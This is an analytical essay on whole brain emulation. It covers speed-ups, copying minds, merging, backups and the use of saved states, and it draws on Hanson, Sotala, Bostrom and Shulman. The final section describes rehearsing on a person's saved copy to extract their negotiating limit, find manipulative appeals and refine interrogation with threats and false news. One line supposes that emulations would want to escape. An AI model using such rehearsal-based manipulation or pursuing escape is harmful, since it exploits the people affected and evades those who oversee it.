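To a faster mind, distances seem greater because messages seem to take longer. Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, which feels like 3.3 seconds to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed and 56 minutes at a million times. The sender waits at least twice as long for a reply, and optical fibre adds about half as much again to the delay. At 1,000 times human speed, a conversation between cities that far apart would have awkward pauses, and at a million times people would probably write letters instead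 of talking.

Hanson's rule for meetings in virtual reality is that the signal delay should be shorter than a person's reaction time. He calculates that emulations at 1,000x have to be within 15 kilometres of each other. This matches a reaction time of a tenth of a second, during which light can travel 15,000 kilometres and back. In general:

greatest distance for a meeting = 15,000 km ÷ speed-up

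People at ordinary speed can therefore meet comfortably across most of the Earth. Emulations at 1,000x can meet across a city, and at 1,000,000x they would have to be in the same large room. These distances are between the computers that run the emulations, since their virtual bodies can appear anywhere.

Moving goods causes longer delays than sending messages. At 1,000x, a van's one-hour trip across a city takes 42 subjective days, and a seven-month flight to Mars takes almost 600 subjective years. Hanson concludes that fast emulations would make most things locally and have very little interest in space travel. Investments would also seem to grow slowly. At 1,000x, an account that pays 5% a year pays about 0.005% per subjective year.

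Fast emulations would therefore have good reason to live close together. Hanson expects them in city centres, along with others whose tasks depend heavily on one another, though he thinks the very fastest would often be on the outskirts. He also expects speeds to cluster, with each common speed about eight times the next one down, and cities to divide into districts by speed. Some clustering seems likely even if the figure of eight is uncertain. An emulation can slow down to talk to a slower one, but if it usually runs at a thousand times human speed, its colleagues will live through about 42 subjective days during an hour-long meeting at human speed.

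An emulation that handles physical objects faces a further difficulty, because a body of ordinary size would seem far too slow. Hanson proposes shrinking the body in proportion to the speed-up. A limb 260 times shorter, with its tip moving at the same speed, completes each movement in 1/260 of the time. In the Extropy article he describes a body 7 millimetres tall for an emulation at about 260x, and in *The Age of Em* one about a millimetre tall for 1,000x. Gravity would seem much weaker to such a body and wind much stronger. The 7-millimetre body would take almost ten subjective seconds to fall its own height, compared with about 0.6 seconds for a person.

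The tiny body is one of Hanson's less secure predictions. He assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second and that engineers could build mechanical computers on the scale of molecules. Even then the brain would use 16 watts, enough to make the body glow in air, so he suggested living underwater to keep cool. But 10¹⁵ operations per second is the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's range. If an emulation needs a thousand times as much computation, the same kind of hardware would draw 16 kilowatts and no longer fit inside the head. Hanson's other suggestion, a fixed brain that controls a small body from a distance, looks more practical, as long as the body stays close enough for signals to arrive in time. Small, quick bodies would shorten the waits in assembly and repair work, but they would not make cells grow faster.

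### The speed explosion

If emulated engineers designed faster computers and then ran on them, each new generation of computers should arrive sooner than the last. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this process a speed explosion. He quotes a version from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about artificial intelligence, but the reasoning works equally well for emulations. Suppose that engineers need two subjective years to double the speed of computers, however fast the computers already are. The first doubling takes two years. The engineers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months:

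2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After four years the engineers would have completed infinitely many doublings. Chalmers does not take this literally, because physical law limits computer speed. But he thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect that speed could get close to those limits fairly quickly. He also notes that Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse its argument from hardware trends.

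The four-year limit depends on engineers' being able to use each new design the moment they finish it. Sotala names the time needed to build the computers as one thing that could stop the process. Suppose that manufacturing adds three months to every generation, however fast the engineers think. The time needed for n doublings is then:

years = 4 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2ⁿ) + n ÷ 4

| Doublings | Speed-up reached | Years with no manufacturing time | Years with three months per generation |
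|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 32x | 3.88 | 5.13 |
| 10 | about 1,000x | 4.00 | 6.50 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000x | 4.00 | 9.00 |

There is no longer a limit point, because the second term grows for as long as the doublings continue. After ten doublings, the engineers would spend 17 hours designing the next computer and then wait three months for it, which they would experience as 256 years. From then on, speed could double at most about once every three months. This growth is still extremely rapid, but it is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite.

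The explosion could still happen if fast engineers improved the factories as well. If each generation of factory took 10% less time than the one before, manufacturing would add only two and a half years in total, and the limit would reappear at six and a half years. But manufacturing time would have to keep shrinking towards zero. Any fixed minimum removes the limit, since a minimum of one day, for example, means that speed cannot double more than once a day. In practice, the length of that minimum matters most, and it depends on chemistry and machinery that more thinking cannot speed up.

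The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took 1.5 times as much work as the last, the series would add up to eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much, every doubling would take two years and progress would not accelerate. Research often does get harder. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, a physicist says this happened with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The early measurements that won a Nobel Prize were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable experiment required stacking several nearly perfect layers and placing wires on them with great precision. One researcher's experience is weak evidence about computer design, but it suggests that assuming a constant two years of work per doubling is optimistic.

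Chalmers traces the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, whose own model is rather different. In the model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, sets out, the number of researchers grows, while the speed of each stays the same. Let c be the size of the research community, counting machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers:

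dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, money buys researchers, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster as their number grows. Solomonoff set A so that a community of size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years. If a year's spending can at first buy machines equal to a tenth of the human community, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 21 years. Solomonoff warned that such an infinity usually means that the equations no longer hold. He pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and he expected the community to grow perhaps a hundredfold in the 11 years. Like Yudkowsky's series, his equations leave out manufacturing time, since they assume that money becomes working machines with no delay.

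Hanson calls it a myth that faster minds would greatly speed up economic growth. He expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks, but largely because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce other equipment. He bases this estimate partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

### Speed or quality

The original person could have done all the work described so far, given more time. A separate question is whether a speed-up would let an emulation solve problems that its original never could. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so he does not count a mind as more intelligent just because it runs faster. Vinge calls a fast human-like mind "weakly superhuman" and reserves "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human mind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight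 after a thousand years of living as a dog.

Bostrom similarly distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can manage. He explains the difference by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it.

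The dog is a good argument against expecting too much from speed, but a dog cannot write, and every emulated adult could. A mathematician who cannot keep a whole proof in mind can divide it into small results, prove and write down each one, and build on them later. People in 1600 had much the same brains as people today, yet they could not have solved most of the problems in a modern physics textbook because they lacked the notation, instruments and earlier results. A fast emulation could work out much of this kind of groundwork by itself, at least where it did not need new measurements, provided it stayed sane and flexible for long enough.

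Extra thinking time barely helps with some problems. Suppose a problem requires a series of choices with ten options each, and nobody can tell whether a choice was right until the end. Every further step multiplies the number of sequences by ten, so a thousandfold speed-up lets the solver search only three steps further, and a millionfold speed-up six. Better judgement can achieve more. A mind with time to try a billion sequences could search nine steps deep. At 1,000 times the speed, it would reach twelve. At its original speed, it would reach almost thirteen if it could see at once that half of the options at each step were hopeless. Real research lies somewhere between this blind search and a textbook exercise, where the next step is usually clear.

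Speed might also lead to quality indirectly. Bostrom thinks his kinds of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning that each is good at different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others. An emulation would do this by learning to improve brains. Speed would help more here than in most sciences because the experimental subject would be another emulation, which could also run fast. At 1,000x, a test that lasted a subjective year would take 8.8 hours. The emulation would still need to know what to change, however. Sotala thinks emulations may find self-improvement harder than designed minds would, especially if the brain remains poorly understood, and Hanson assumes emulations will allow only a limited set of small improvements.

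A speed-up alone would probably be enough to solve many problems that remain open because nobody has had fifty years to spend on them. It looks much less promising for problems that leave even the best people with no idea which approach to try. An operator could partly make up for this by choosing whom to emulate, since a speed-up multiplies whatever ability the original had.

*Superintelligence 5* also compares one fast mind with a group of minds at ordinary speed. In its example, a person at ten times human speed could find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only slightly quicker than one. A group has to divide tasks and spend effort on communication, which a single mind avoids. On this view, one fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task. Groups often do better than individuals because their members know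 different things and try different approaches, but the guide argues that a single fast mind could try varied approaches too, one after another.

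## What many copies of one mind can get done

A surgeon needs about twenty years of school, university and hospital practice, and every new surgeon has to start from the beginning. An emulated surgeon would need to train only once, and the operator could then run as many copies as the hardware allowed, each fully skilled from the start. Hanson told Gizmodo that one emulation could train as a good lawyer and then become a billion good lawyers.

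Sotala compares the cost of copying an emulation with the cost of raising and training a person. Parents in the United States spent between $216,000 and $252,000 on average to raise a child to 18, according to 2010 figures. Most people need two or even three decades before they can do productive work, and a surgeon's training costs extra. Copying an emulation takes very little time and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware.

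But that hardware is expensive. Sotala reports that Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars, about four times the cost of the child, to buy enough computing for one human-speed emulation sometime between 2019 and 2044, depending on how detailed the emulation must be. Even 10¹⁸ operations per second, the low end of their likely range, would cost tens of millions of dollars with the processors in xAI's Colossus. Copying would therefore save time long before it saved money. For example, a hospital that needs 500 surgeons next month can't train them that quickly, however much it spends.

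The cost of training matters less as the number of copies grows:

cost per trained copy = cost of training ÷ number of copies + cost of hardware

If the training cost $10 million and the operator made 10,000 copies, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each. An operator could therefore afford to train one mind far more carefully than anyone trains a person today, or to train many and keep the best. Karnofsky suggests that a mind could copy itself hundreds of times to try different ways of learning a skill, then copy the most successful version. If the trainees' final skill follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The gain is proportional to the spread, which helps explain why Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little. Copies of one person would vary less than different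 people do, though, and a poor test would select lucky trainees as well as good ones.

The first skills to be copied would be ones people already had. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of younger people, who learn better.

The number of copies an operator could run depends on how much computing each one needs. Sotala estimates that a mind needing 10¹³ operations per second could spread 12,000 copies of itself over hijacked personal computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. Together, those computers would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about an eighth of what a single emulation would need if it required 10¹⁸.

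### Ways of dividing the work

Copies are easiest to use when the work comes in separate cases. A hundred copies of a tax lawyer can each take a different client without needing to speak to one another, so they do a hundred times as much work as one. Much ordinary employment is like this, including most medicine, teaching and customer service.

A hundred copies of a gifted physicist could each study a different subject for ten years and then work as a team whose members think and explain things in the same way. Whether they would beat outsiders in every subject depends on how general the physicist's talent is. They might make poor negotiators, for example, even after ten years of practice. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive copy families, which implies that no one person would be best at everything.

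When a job needs several kinds of people, Hanson expects operators to copy the whole team. Copies of a surgeon, an anaesthetist and two nurses who have worked together for years would keep their working habits as well as their separate skills, so a hospital would not have to wait for those habits to form, as it does when it hires four strangers.

A short-lived copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires when its task is finished. He thinks spurs would do most of the work in an emulation society, often on tasks that take a subjective hour, and would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The saving comes mainly from avoiding rest, since a spur starts fresh and ends before it needs to sleep. An emulation that works 12 hours a day needs two hours of hardware for every hour of work, or 2.8 if it also takes two days off a week.

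The drawback of that saving, as Hanson notes, is that nobody learns from the work. Suppose that a worker takes 20% less time per case whenever the number of finished cases doubles. One worker doing 100 cases in a row would take about 33 times as long as the first case took. A hundred short-lived copies, each doing one case as a beginner, would take a total of 100 times as long as that first case. The extra work would cancel Hanson's saving completely. But an expert who had already done 10,000 cases would get only 0.3% quicker over the next hundred, so forgetting them would make almost no difference. Short-lived copies therefore suit people who have little left to learn about a job, and Hanson expects most emulations to be near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more.

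Short-lived copies can also judge secret information without passing it on. An auditor's copy could read a company's private records, report only whether it had found fraud, and then end. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer that outputs only a single yes or no. A seller who cannot reveal an invention before a sale could put a copy of herself into the safe with a copy of the buyer. Her copy explains the invention, the buyer's copy answers whether it is worth the price, and both end. The buyer gets the answer he would have given if he had known the secret. All of this depends on both sides trusting the computer.

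*Re: Uploading: End of the mundane*, a mailing-list post, quotes Joe Jenkins's simple plan for using short-lived copies. He imagines coming back from a two-week holiday to 1,000 hours of work. A hundred copies of him work for ten hours each, write notes on what they have learned, and end. He reads the notes and leaves for another two weeks. The post considers the situation after 26 rounds, when the copies would have done 26,000 hours of work and each new copy would start from a man who had spent most of a year on holiday and knew his job only from notes.

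Reading the notes takes time too. If W is the hours of work, n the number of copies and r the hours that the original needs to read one report, then:

total time = W ÷ n + r × n

More copies finish the work sooner but produce more to read. The total time is shortest when the number of copies, n, is the square root of W ÷ r, where W is the hours of work and r is the hours needed to read one report. For Jenkins's 1,000 hours of work, with reports that take three minutes to read, the best number is about 141 copies, and he is done after 14 hours. If each report took half an hour to read, the best number would be 45 copies, and he would need 45 hours.

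If the original ran at 100x as director, it would read each report in under two seconds of clock time. The best number of copies would rise to about 1,400, and the whole job would take an hour and 25 minutes. The director would use as much computing as 100 of the workers, about 7% of the total. Intermediate copies could also summarise the reports for the director, though each summary would leave something out. But each of the 1,400 copies would do only 42 minutes of work, and many jobs can't be divided into pieces that small.

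### How finely a hard problem can be split

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, observed in 1975 that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The newcomers need training from people who are already busy, and the number of pairs who may have to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. Sotala likewise notes that human organisations become less efficient as they grow.

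In 2020, Ought, a research non-profit, tested dividing thinking into much smaller pieces. Its researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews, some true and some false. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. The participants identified some of the false claims by finding an implausible step. But judging a step in isolation was hard, and they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though no argument had more than five steps.

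In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams more often took a field in a new direction, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The pattern may partly reflect which projects attract large teams, so it does not show that splitting a large team would make its work more original.

All this evidence comes from ordinary people, and copies would avoid one of their main difficulties. Hanson's *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* describes one emulation that plans a job, trains for it and then splits into the many copies that carry it out. Every copy remembers the whole plan, the rejected alternatives and the reasons, so none needs a briefing, unlike Ought's participants, who had never seen the rest of the argument. Brooks worried about newcomers, but copies would arrive already trained.

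However, copies don't automatically share what they learn after they split. Suppose twenty copies of an engineer each design part of a bridge, and the one working on the foundations discovers that the soil is weak. The other nineteen will keep designing a bridge that is too heavy until someone tells them. The operator could replace them all with twenty new copies of the one who knows about the soil, but would then lose whatever the others had worked out. Extra copies therefore help less on projects where discoveries in one part often affect the others.

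Extra copies may also repeat one another's work. Economists often allow for this by treating research output as proportional to nᵏ, where n is the number of researchers and k is less than one. If k is 0.75, a hundred researchers achieve about 32 times as much as one, and if k is 0.5 they achieve ten times as much. Nobody knows what k would be for copies. If a hundred people each chose at random from a hundred equally promising approaches, they would try about 63 of them, whereas a hundred copies of one person would probably all prefer the same one. The operator can avoid this by assigning each copy a different approach, provided somebody has already thought of all hundred.

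### A hundred copies or a hundredfold speed-up

As long as cost is proportional to speed, the hardware that runs 100 copies at human speed could instead run one mind at 100 times human speed. Which achieves more depends on whether some parts of the job must be finished before others can start.

| Job | 100 copies at human speed | One mind at 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 contracts, each a week's work | 1 week | 1 week |
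| A proof in 100 steps, each a week's work and dependent on the last | 100 weeks | 1 week |
| 100 one-hour interviews with ordinary people | 1 hour | 100 hours, one at a time |

The fast mind does as well as the copies on the contracts and far better on the proof. It also avoids the duplication in the economists' formula, because it knows what it has already tried. If k is 0.5, a hundred copies do ten years' research in a year, while one mind running at 100x does a hundred years' research.

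A fast machine could also conduct the interviews, because it does not have to run only one mind. It could run one copy for a few thousandths of a second, save it, load the next and continue through all hundred. Each copy would advance at human speed on average, and the people being interviewed would not notice the pauses. The machine would need enough memory to store a hundred minds and would lose some time switching between them. A hundred slow machines could not imitate a fast one on the proof, because each step cannot start until the previous one is finished. At the same price, the fast machine would be the better choice for almost any job that consisted only of thinking.

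In practice there are several reasons to prefer more copies to a faster mind. Adding processors eventually stops making an emulation faster, as it already does in small brain simulations, and after that the operator can use more hardware only by running more minds. By Hanson's rule for meetings, emulations running at 100x have to be within 150 kilometres of each other to meet, whereas copies could run on machines in a hundred different countries. Copies can also work with a hundred instruments or robots in different places without any signal delay. And if most of a job is waiting for experiments, a fast mind will finish it only a little sooner, while a hundred copies could run a hundred experiments at once.

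A single fast mind also ages quickly. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become less flexible with experience, and he expects emulations to become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries. At 100x, that is a few years of clock time. One mind that spent ten years on each of a hundred fields would have to study for a thousand subjective years and still remember the first field at the end. If a hundred copies each learned one field, each would age only ten years. The operator could train the copies one after another on a fast machine, starting each from the same young state, but would end up with a hundred specialists rather than one mind that knew all hundred fields.

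### Shared blind spots

Averaging many people's estimates usually improves them because people make different mistakes, and those that are too high offset those that are too low. Copies of one person share an education, habits of thought and any mistaken beliefs that they had when they split. Suppose that each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of their judgements then has an error variance of:

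σ² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

As the number of judges, n, grows, the second term shrinks and the first stays the same. Dividing 1 by the part in brackets gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Limit as judges are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
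| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent judges, and a million are worth no more than two. Adding one equally good judge from outside the copy family, whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would raise the total to about three, so an operator would gain more from that judge than from any number of further copies. This is compatible with Hanson's forecast that members of an emulation team would be alike in features such as age but would combine different sources of information and styles of thinking.

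Nobody can measure the correlation for emulations yet, and it would depend on how the operator used them. If the software contained no randomness, two copies started from the same state and given the same input would give the same answer, so the second would add nothing. Giving them different evidence, or the same evidence in a different order, would lower the correlation. So would telling half of them to assume a disputed claim is true and the other half to assume it is false. Years of training in different fields would probably lower it further, though all the copies would still have the same childhood and temperament.

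When a correct answer is easy to recognise, only one copy needs to find it. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of finding an answer that the original person is capable of finding. If their attempts are independent, a hundred copies would find it more than 99% of the time. But if there is a 40% chance that the original person could never think of the answer, the copies' success rate cannot exceed 60%, however many there are. Checking has the same weakness, since a copy reviewing another copy's proof will tend to accept the steps that the other wrongly thought obvious.

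The similarity of copies makes them useful for comparisons. Karnofsky suggests that people could test themselves for prejudice by having copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or gender. If the copies reach different conclusions, the difference must come from the speaker or from chance, because the listeners and the argument are the same. He also imagines a person who makes a copy to try several years of meditation, perhaps at high speed, and takes it up only if the copy is glad to have done so. Researchers today need large groups of volunteers to study such questions, and hope that the differences between people will even out.

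Correlated errors make comparisons between groups of copies more precise, although they make averages less so. If one group of m copies receives a treatment and another group of m does not, their shared errors cancel when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. The variance of the difference is 2σ² × (1 − r) ÷ m. With r at 0.9, a trial on copies would need only a tenth as many subjects as a trial on unrelated people. Sotala describes improving minds this way, with thousands or even millions of copies each testing a different change to the brain, although some harmful effects might take a long time to appear. Researchers would learn only what works for the person who was copied, so they would still have to repeat the trial with copies of other people.

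### Bringing the results back together

Copies would usually share their findings by telling one another, and Sotala thinks they would do this better than ordinary colleagues. People misunderstand each other partly because they attach different ideas to the same words, but copies start with the same ideas attached to every word. A copy might therefore understand a note that would puzzle a stranger. Hanson adds that emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into the same state of activity. This would work best between recent copies, whose brains had changed least since they split.

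Copies can share facts through written reports much better than they can share skills. A copy that has spent ten years learning to diagnose rare diseases can write down its rules, but much of its ability lies in noticing which details matter, which another copy would need long practice to learn. An operator who wants more diagnosticians can copy the one who already has the skill. Combining two skills is harder. Suppose one copy has spent ten years on immunology and another has spent ten years on statistics, and a new idea would occur only to someone who knew both subjects well. Unless the two copies can be merged, one of them has to study the other's subject for ten years. At 10x speed that takes one year of clock time, so speed can partly replace merging.

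Sotala considers minds that share skills as modules, so that once one mind had mastered something, all the others could install it. In the extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, a whole population would rely on a few shared modules and learn very little individually. This assumes that a skill occupies an identifiable part of the mind and still works when moved to another, and Sotala says that the advantage shrinks if minds are hard to understand and modify. Sharing skills this way seems more likely to suit artificial minds designed in modules than emulations of an evolved brain.

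Merging whole minds faces the same difficulty throughout the brain. A simplified example shows why averaging the connections would fail. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and before the split the smell of smoke gives it an input of 8. One copy learns to react to smoke, which raises the input to 11, while the other doesn't and stays at 8. The average is 9.5, so the merged mind does not react and has lost what the first copy learned.

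Adding both copies' changes to the original values would work better. The first copy raised the input by 3 and the second didn't change it, so the merged value is 11 and the reaction survives. But suppose the input from the smell of toast also began at 8, and each copy happened to raise it by 1.5 while learning other things. Neither copy reacts to toast at 9.5, but the merged mind does, because adding both changes brings the input to 11. In a real brain, each copy would also have grown some connections that the other lacked. Copies that had been apart for an hour might differ little enough for the method to work, but after ten years such accidental effects would probably be widespread.

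Sotala and the neural network researcher Harri Valpola proposed in 2012 to connect minds instead of averaging them. They start from an "exocortex", an implant that connects to a person's brain and gradually takes over work from the cortex. An exocortex shared by two brains, or a direct link between two emulations, could let signals pass between them much as they pass between the two halves of one brain. Each half has learned to use the signals the other sends, and linked minds would have to learn to do the same. A weak link would only help them communicate better, but Sotala and Valpola think that a strong enough one might make them a single mind.

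Joining copies this way avoids having to work out what every changed connection means, because the brains would learn to use each other. Unlike a merged copy, the joined mind would still run on two brains' worth of hardware, or a hundred brains' worth for a hundred copies. Nobody knows whether a brain could learn to use that many others. The two halves of an ordinary brain grow up together, while the copies would have to connect as adults, after years of adapting to different work.

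Hanson's view of brains gives a reason to doubt that even a good link between copies would combine the results of long specialisation. He expects only small improvements to brains, and he thinks that adapting to one kind of work makes a brain less able to adapt to others. As a copy becomes a good immunologist, it also changes what it notices and which explanations it tries first. A copy that becomes a statistician changes the same habits in a different way, and a merged mind could not keep both sets of habits where they conflict. Hanson also forecasts that short-lived copies will end or retire without merging back into anyone, so most of the work in an emulation society would leave no memory in anyone still working.

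## Backups, restored states and stolen copies

A fire, a failed disk or a mistyped command could destroy a running emulation, as it could any other data. In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) count backup copies among the technology's benefits, provided that people can settle the ethical questions and doubts about identity.

If the operator saved an emulation at noon and its machine failed at four, the restored emulation would wake up believing it was noon, without any skill it had gained or decision it had made since. Other people would still remember what it had told them that afternoon, and might hold it to a promise it couldn't recall. If failures come at random moments, the average loss is half the time between saves, which is three and a half days with weekly saves and two and a half minutes with saves every five minutes.

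Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save their state at least every five subjective minutes. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports another of his estimates, which allows a rough check. An emulation needs about as much memory however slowly it runs, so below a certain speed the memory costs more than the computing. Hanson puts that speed at one ten-billionth of human speed in his middle estimate and one millionth in his highest. On the middle estimate, holding one state in memory therefore costs about a ten-billionth as much as running the emulation at human speed for the same time. Saving every five minutes for a year produces about 105,000 states. By the end of the year, keeping them all would add about 0.001% to the cost of running the emulation on the middle estimate, and about 10% on the highest.

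Moving the data may be harder than paying to store it. If each of 100 trillion synapses takes four bytes, a full state takes up 400 terabytes. Saving one every five subjective minutes would require writing 1.3 terabytes per second at human speed and 1.3 petabytes per second at 1,000x, where the saves are 0.3 seconds apart. An operator would probably record only what had changed since the previous save.

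Old saves are useful too. If a software fault damages an emulation's memory for three weeks before anyone notices, every save from those weeks contains the damage. An operator could keep saves that are roughly 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes old, and so on, with each age double the last. About 24 saves would cover a century, and an emulation restored to a point before the fault would never lose much more than twice the time since the fault began.

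*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction written as the terms of use for an uploaded man, treats rolling back a running copy of him to an earlier save as much the same as deleting that copy, and requires his prior consent. It advises users to pause him and store his state if they no longer want him.

### How many copies survival takes

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how many copies a person, or anything else that can be copied, would need in order to last. Let p be the chance that one copy fails in a given period, and n the number of copies. If the copies fail independently and the operator replaces every lost copy from a survivor, then:

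chance of losing every copy in one period = pⁿ

With a 1% chance of failure per copy per year, a few copies make an enormous difference.

| Copies | Chance of losing all in a year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

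The calculation assumes that replacing a copy takes much less time than the usual gap between failures. The period in the formula is the time between inspections, because a failed copy gives no protection until someone notices and replaces it. The table assumes one inspection a year. If the operator checked three copies every day instead, all three would have to fail on the same day, and the yearly risk would fall by a factor of about 133,000. Checking more often can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another copy.

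No fixed number of copies can last for ever. Let q₁ be the chance of losing every copy in the first period, q₂ the chance in the second, and so on:

chance of surviving for ever = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃) × ...

If n never changes, every factor is the same number below one, so the product shrinks to zero. If n grows fast enough for the q's to have a finite sum, the product stays above zero. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that logarithmic growth is enough. If the number of copies in period t is the logarithm of t to base a, then q in that period is t to the power −b, where b = ln(1/p) ÷ ln(a). These terms have a finite sum when b is greater than 1, which requires a to be smaller than 1/p.

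If p is 1% a year, the emulation has a chance of surviving for ever only if the operator adds a copy each time its age multiplies by some number smaller than 100. Adding one at every tenfold increase would mean one copy for the first nine years, two until year 99, three until year 999, and only ten after a billion years. The chance of surviving for ever would be about 90%, or 99.9% if the operator started with two copies. If the operator added a copy only at every hundredfold increase, the emulation would have about a 37% chance of getting through each stage and, with infinitely many stages, would eventually be lost.

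### When one event destroys every copy

These results hold only if the copies fail independently, and Sandberg and Armstrong call ensuring this a very hard problem in practice. A war could destroy every site that holds a copy, a flaw in the emulation software could corrupt all the copies at once, or an owner could order their deletion. If such an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, two copies have a 33% chance of lasting 1,000 years, three have 36.7% and four have 36.8%. Once there are two copies, the operator would gain more by reducing the shared risk than by adding more copies.

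Sandberg and Armstrong show that partial correlation between failures does less harm than full correlation. In their example, some of the copies always fail together and the rest fail independently. If half fail together, four copies are as safe as three independent ones, and if 90% do, twenty copies are needed for the same safety. But if the chance of losing every copy at once never falls towards zero, no number of copies can make survival last for ever.

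Some shared risks come from the backup system, which might fail to notice that a copy is missing or might replace it with a faulty one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent systems, with another to replace any that break. Ordinary archives face a similar problem. *Understanding Data Survivability in Archival Storage Systems* (2012) distinguishes the reliability of a storage device from the survival of the data, which usually sit on several devices, and describes a way to track the condition of every copy. Neither measure helps against an owner who wants the emulation gone, because a good record of where the copies are also makes them easier to delete.

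### Working from the best moment

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how saved states could let an emulation do more work. People work much better at some times than at others because of tiredness, distraction and boredom, and do no work while asleep. An operator could save an emulation regularly, find the state in which it worked best, and start a fresh short-lived copy from that state for every task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

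That estimate is plausible for someone whose performance varies a lot. If a worker works for half of each day, at 60% of peak on average, an hour of hardware time yields the equivalent of 0.3 hours of peak work. Copies that always start at the peak and end before it fades would yield 3.3 times as much. Much of this gain comes from avoiding rest, as Hanson expects short-lived copies to do, and the remainder comes from choosing the best moment to copy.

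The operator can find the peak fairly easily by giving copies from many saved states the same test and repeating it to rule out luck. Different tasks may need different states, since a mood that suits proofreading may not suit inventing things. Saved states also go out of date. A copy started from a peak state saved two years ago knows nothing of the project since then, and catching up uses some of its most productive time. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting a copy learn what the task requires, saving it again and starting the short subtasks from that new state. This works best for jobs that split into many pieces requiring the same background knowledge.

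Karnofsky's plan of training many copies and keeping the most successful could also be repeated. In Shulman's version, the best copy from each round becomes the template for the next. A school can't do this, because its best pupil can't pass on everything she has learned to next year's class. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies trained in one round would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Ten rounds of 100 copies, each starting from the previous winner, would produce a total gain of about 25 standard deviations if every round had the same spread. The gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out, and the final winner would have aged by the length of ten courses.

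Shulman, like Sotala, would also use copies to test changes to the brain itself. He expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on being able to delete those copies. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists proposed rights for conscious emulations, including the right not to be experimented on and the right not to be shut down against their will. An operator who respected both rights could use only copies that agreed to take part and to be shut down afterwards. Shulman expects some emulations to agree for the sake of shared aims, while those concerned with their own survival would rather escape.

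### Rehearsing on a saved state

Someone else who held a saved state could run similar tests for their own benefit. A buyer with a saved state of the seller could start a copy, make a final offer, note the reply, end the copy and repeat with a different offer. Each copy would think it was hearing the first offer. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $120,000, and the buyer knows only that her limit is between $100,000 and $200,000. The buyer can halve the range with each rehearsal and find her limit to within $100 after ten. He can then offer the real seller slightly more than her limit and keep almost all the benefit of the deal.

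Rehearsing on a copy also makes persuasion easier. If someone has 500 different appeals, each with an independent 1% chance of moving the copy, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will work. They can repeat the successful appeal a hundred more times from the same saved state to see whether it worked by luck, and then try it on the original. An interrogator could alternate between threats, kindness and false news of a colleague's confession, learning from each attempt and then restoring the prisoner to a state from before it.

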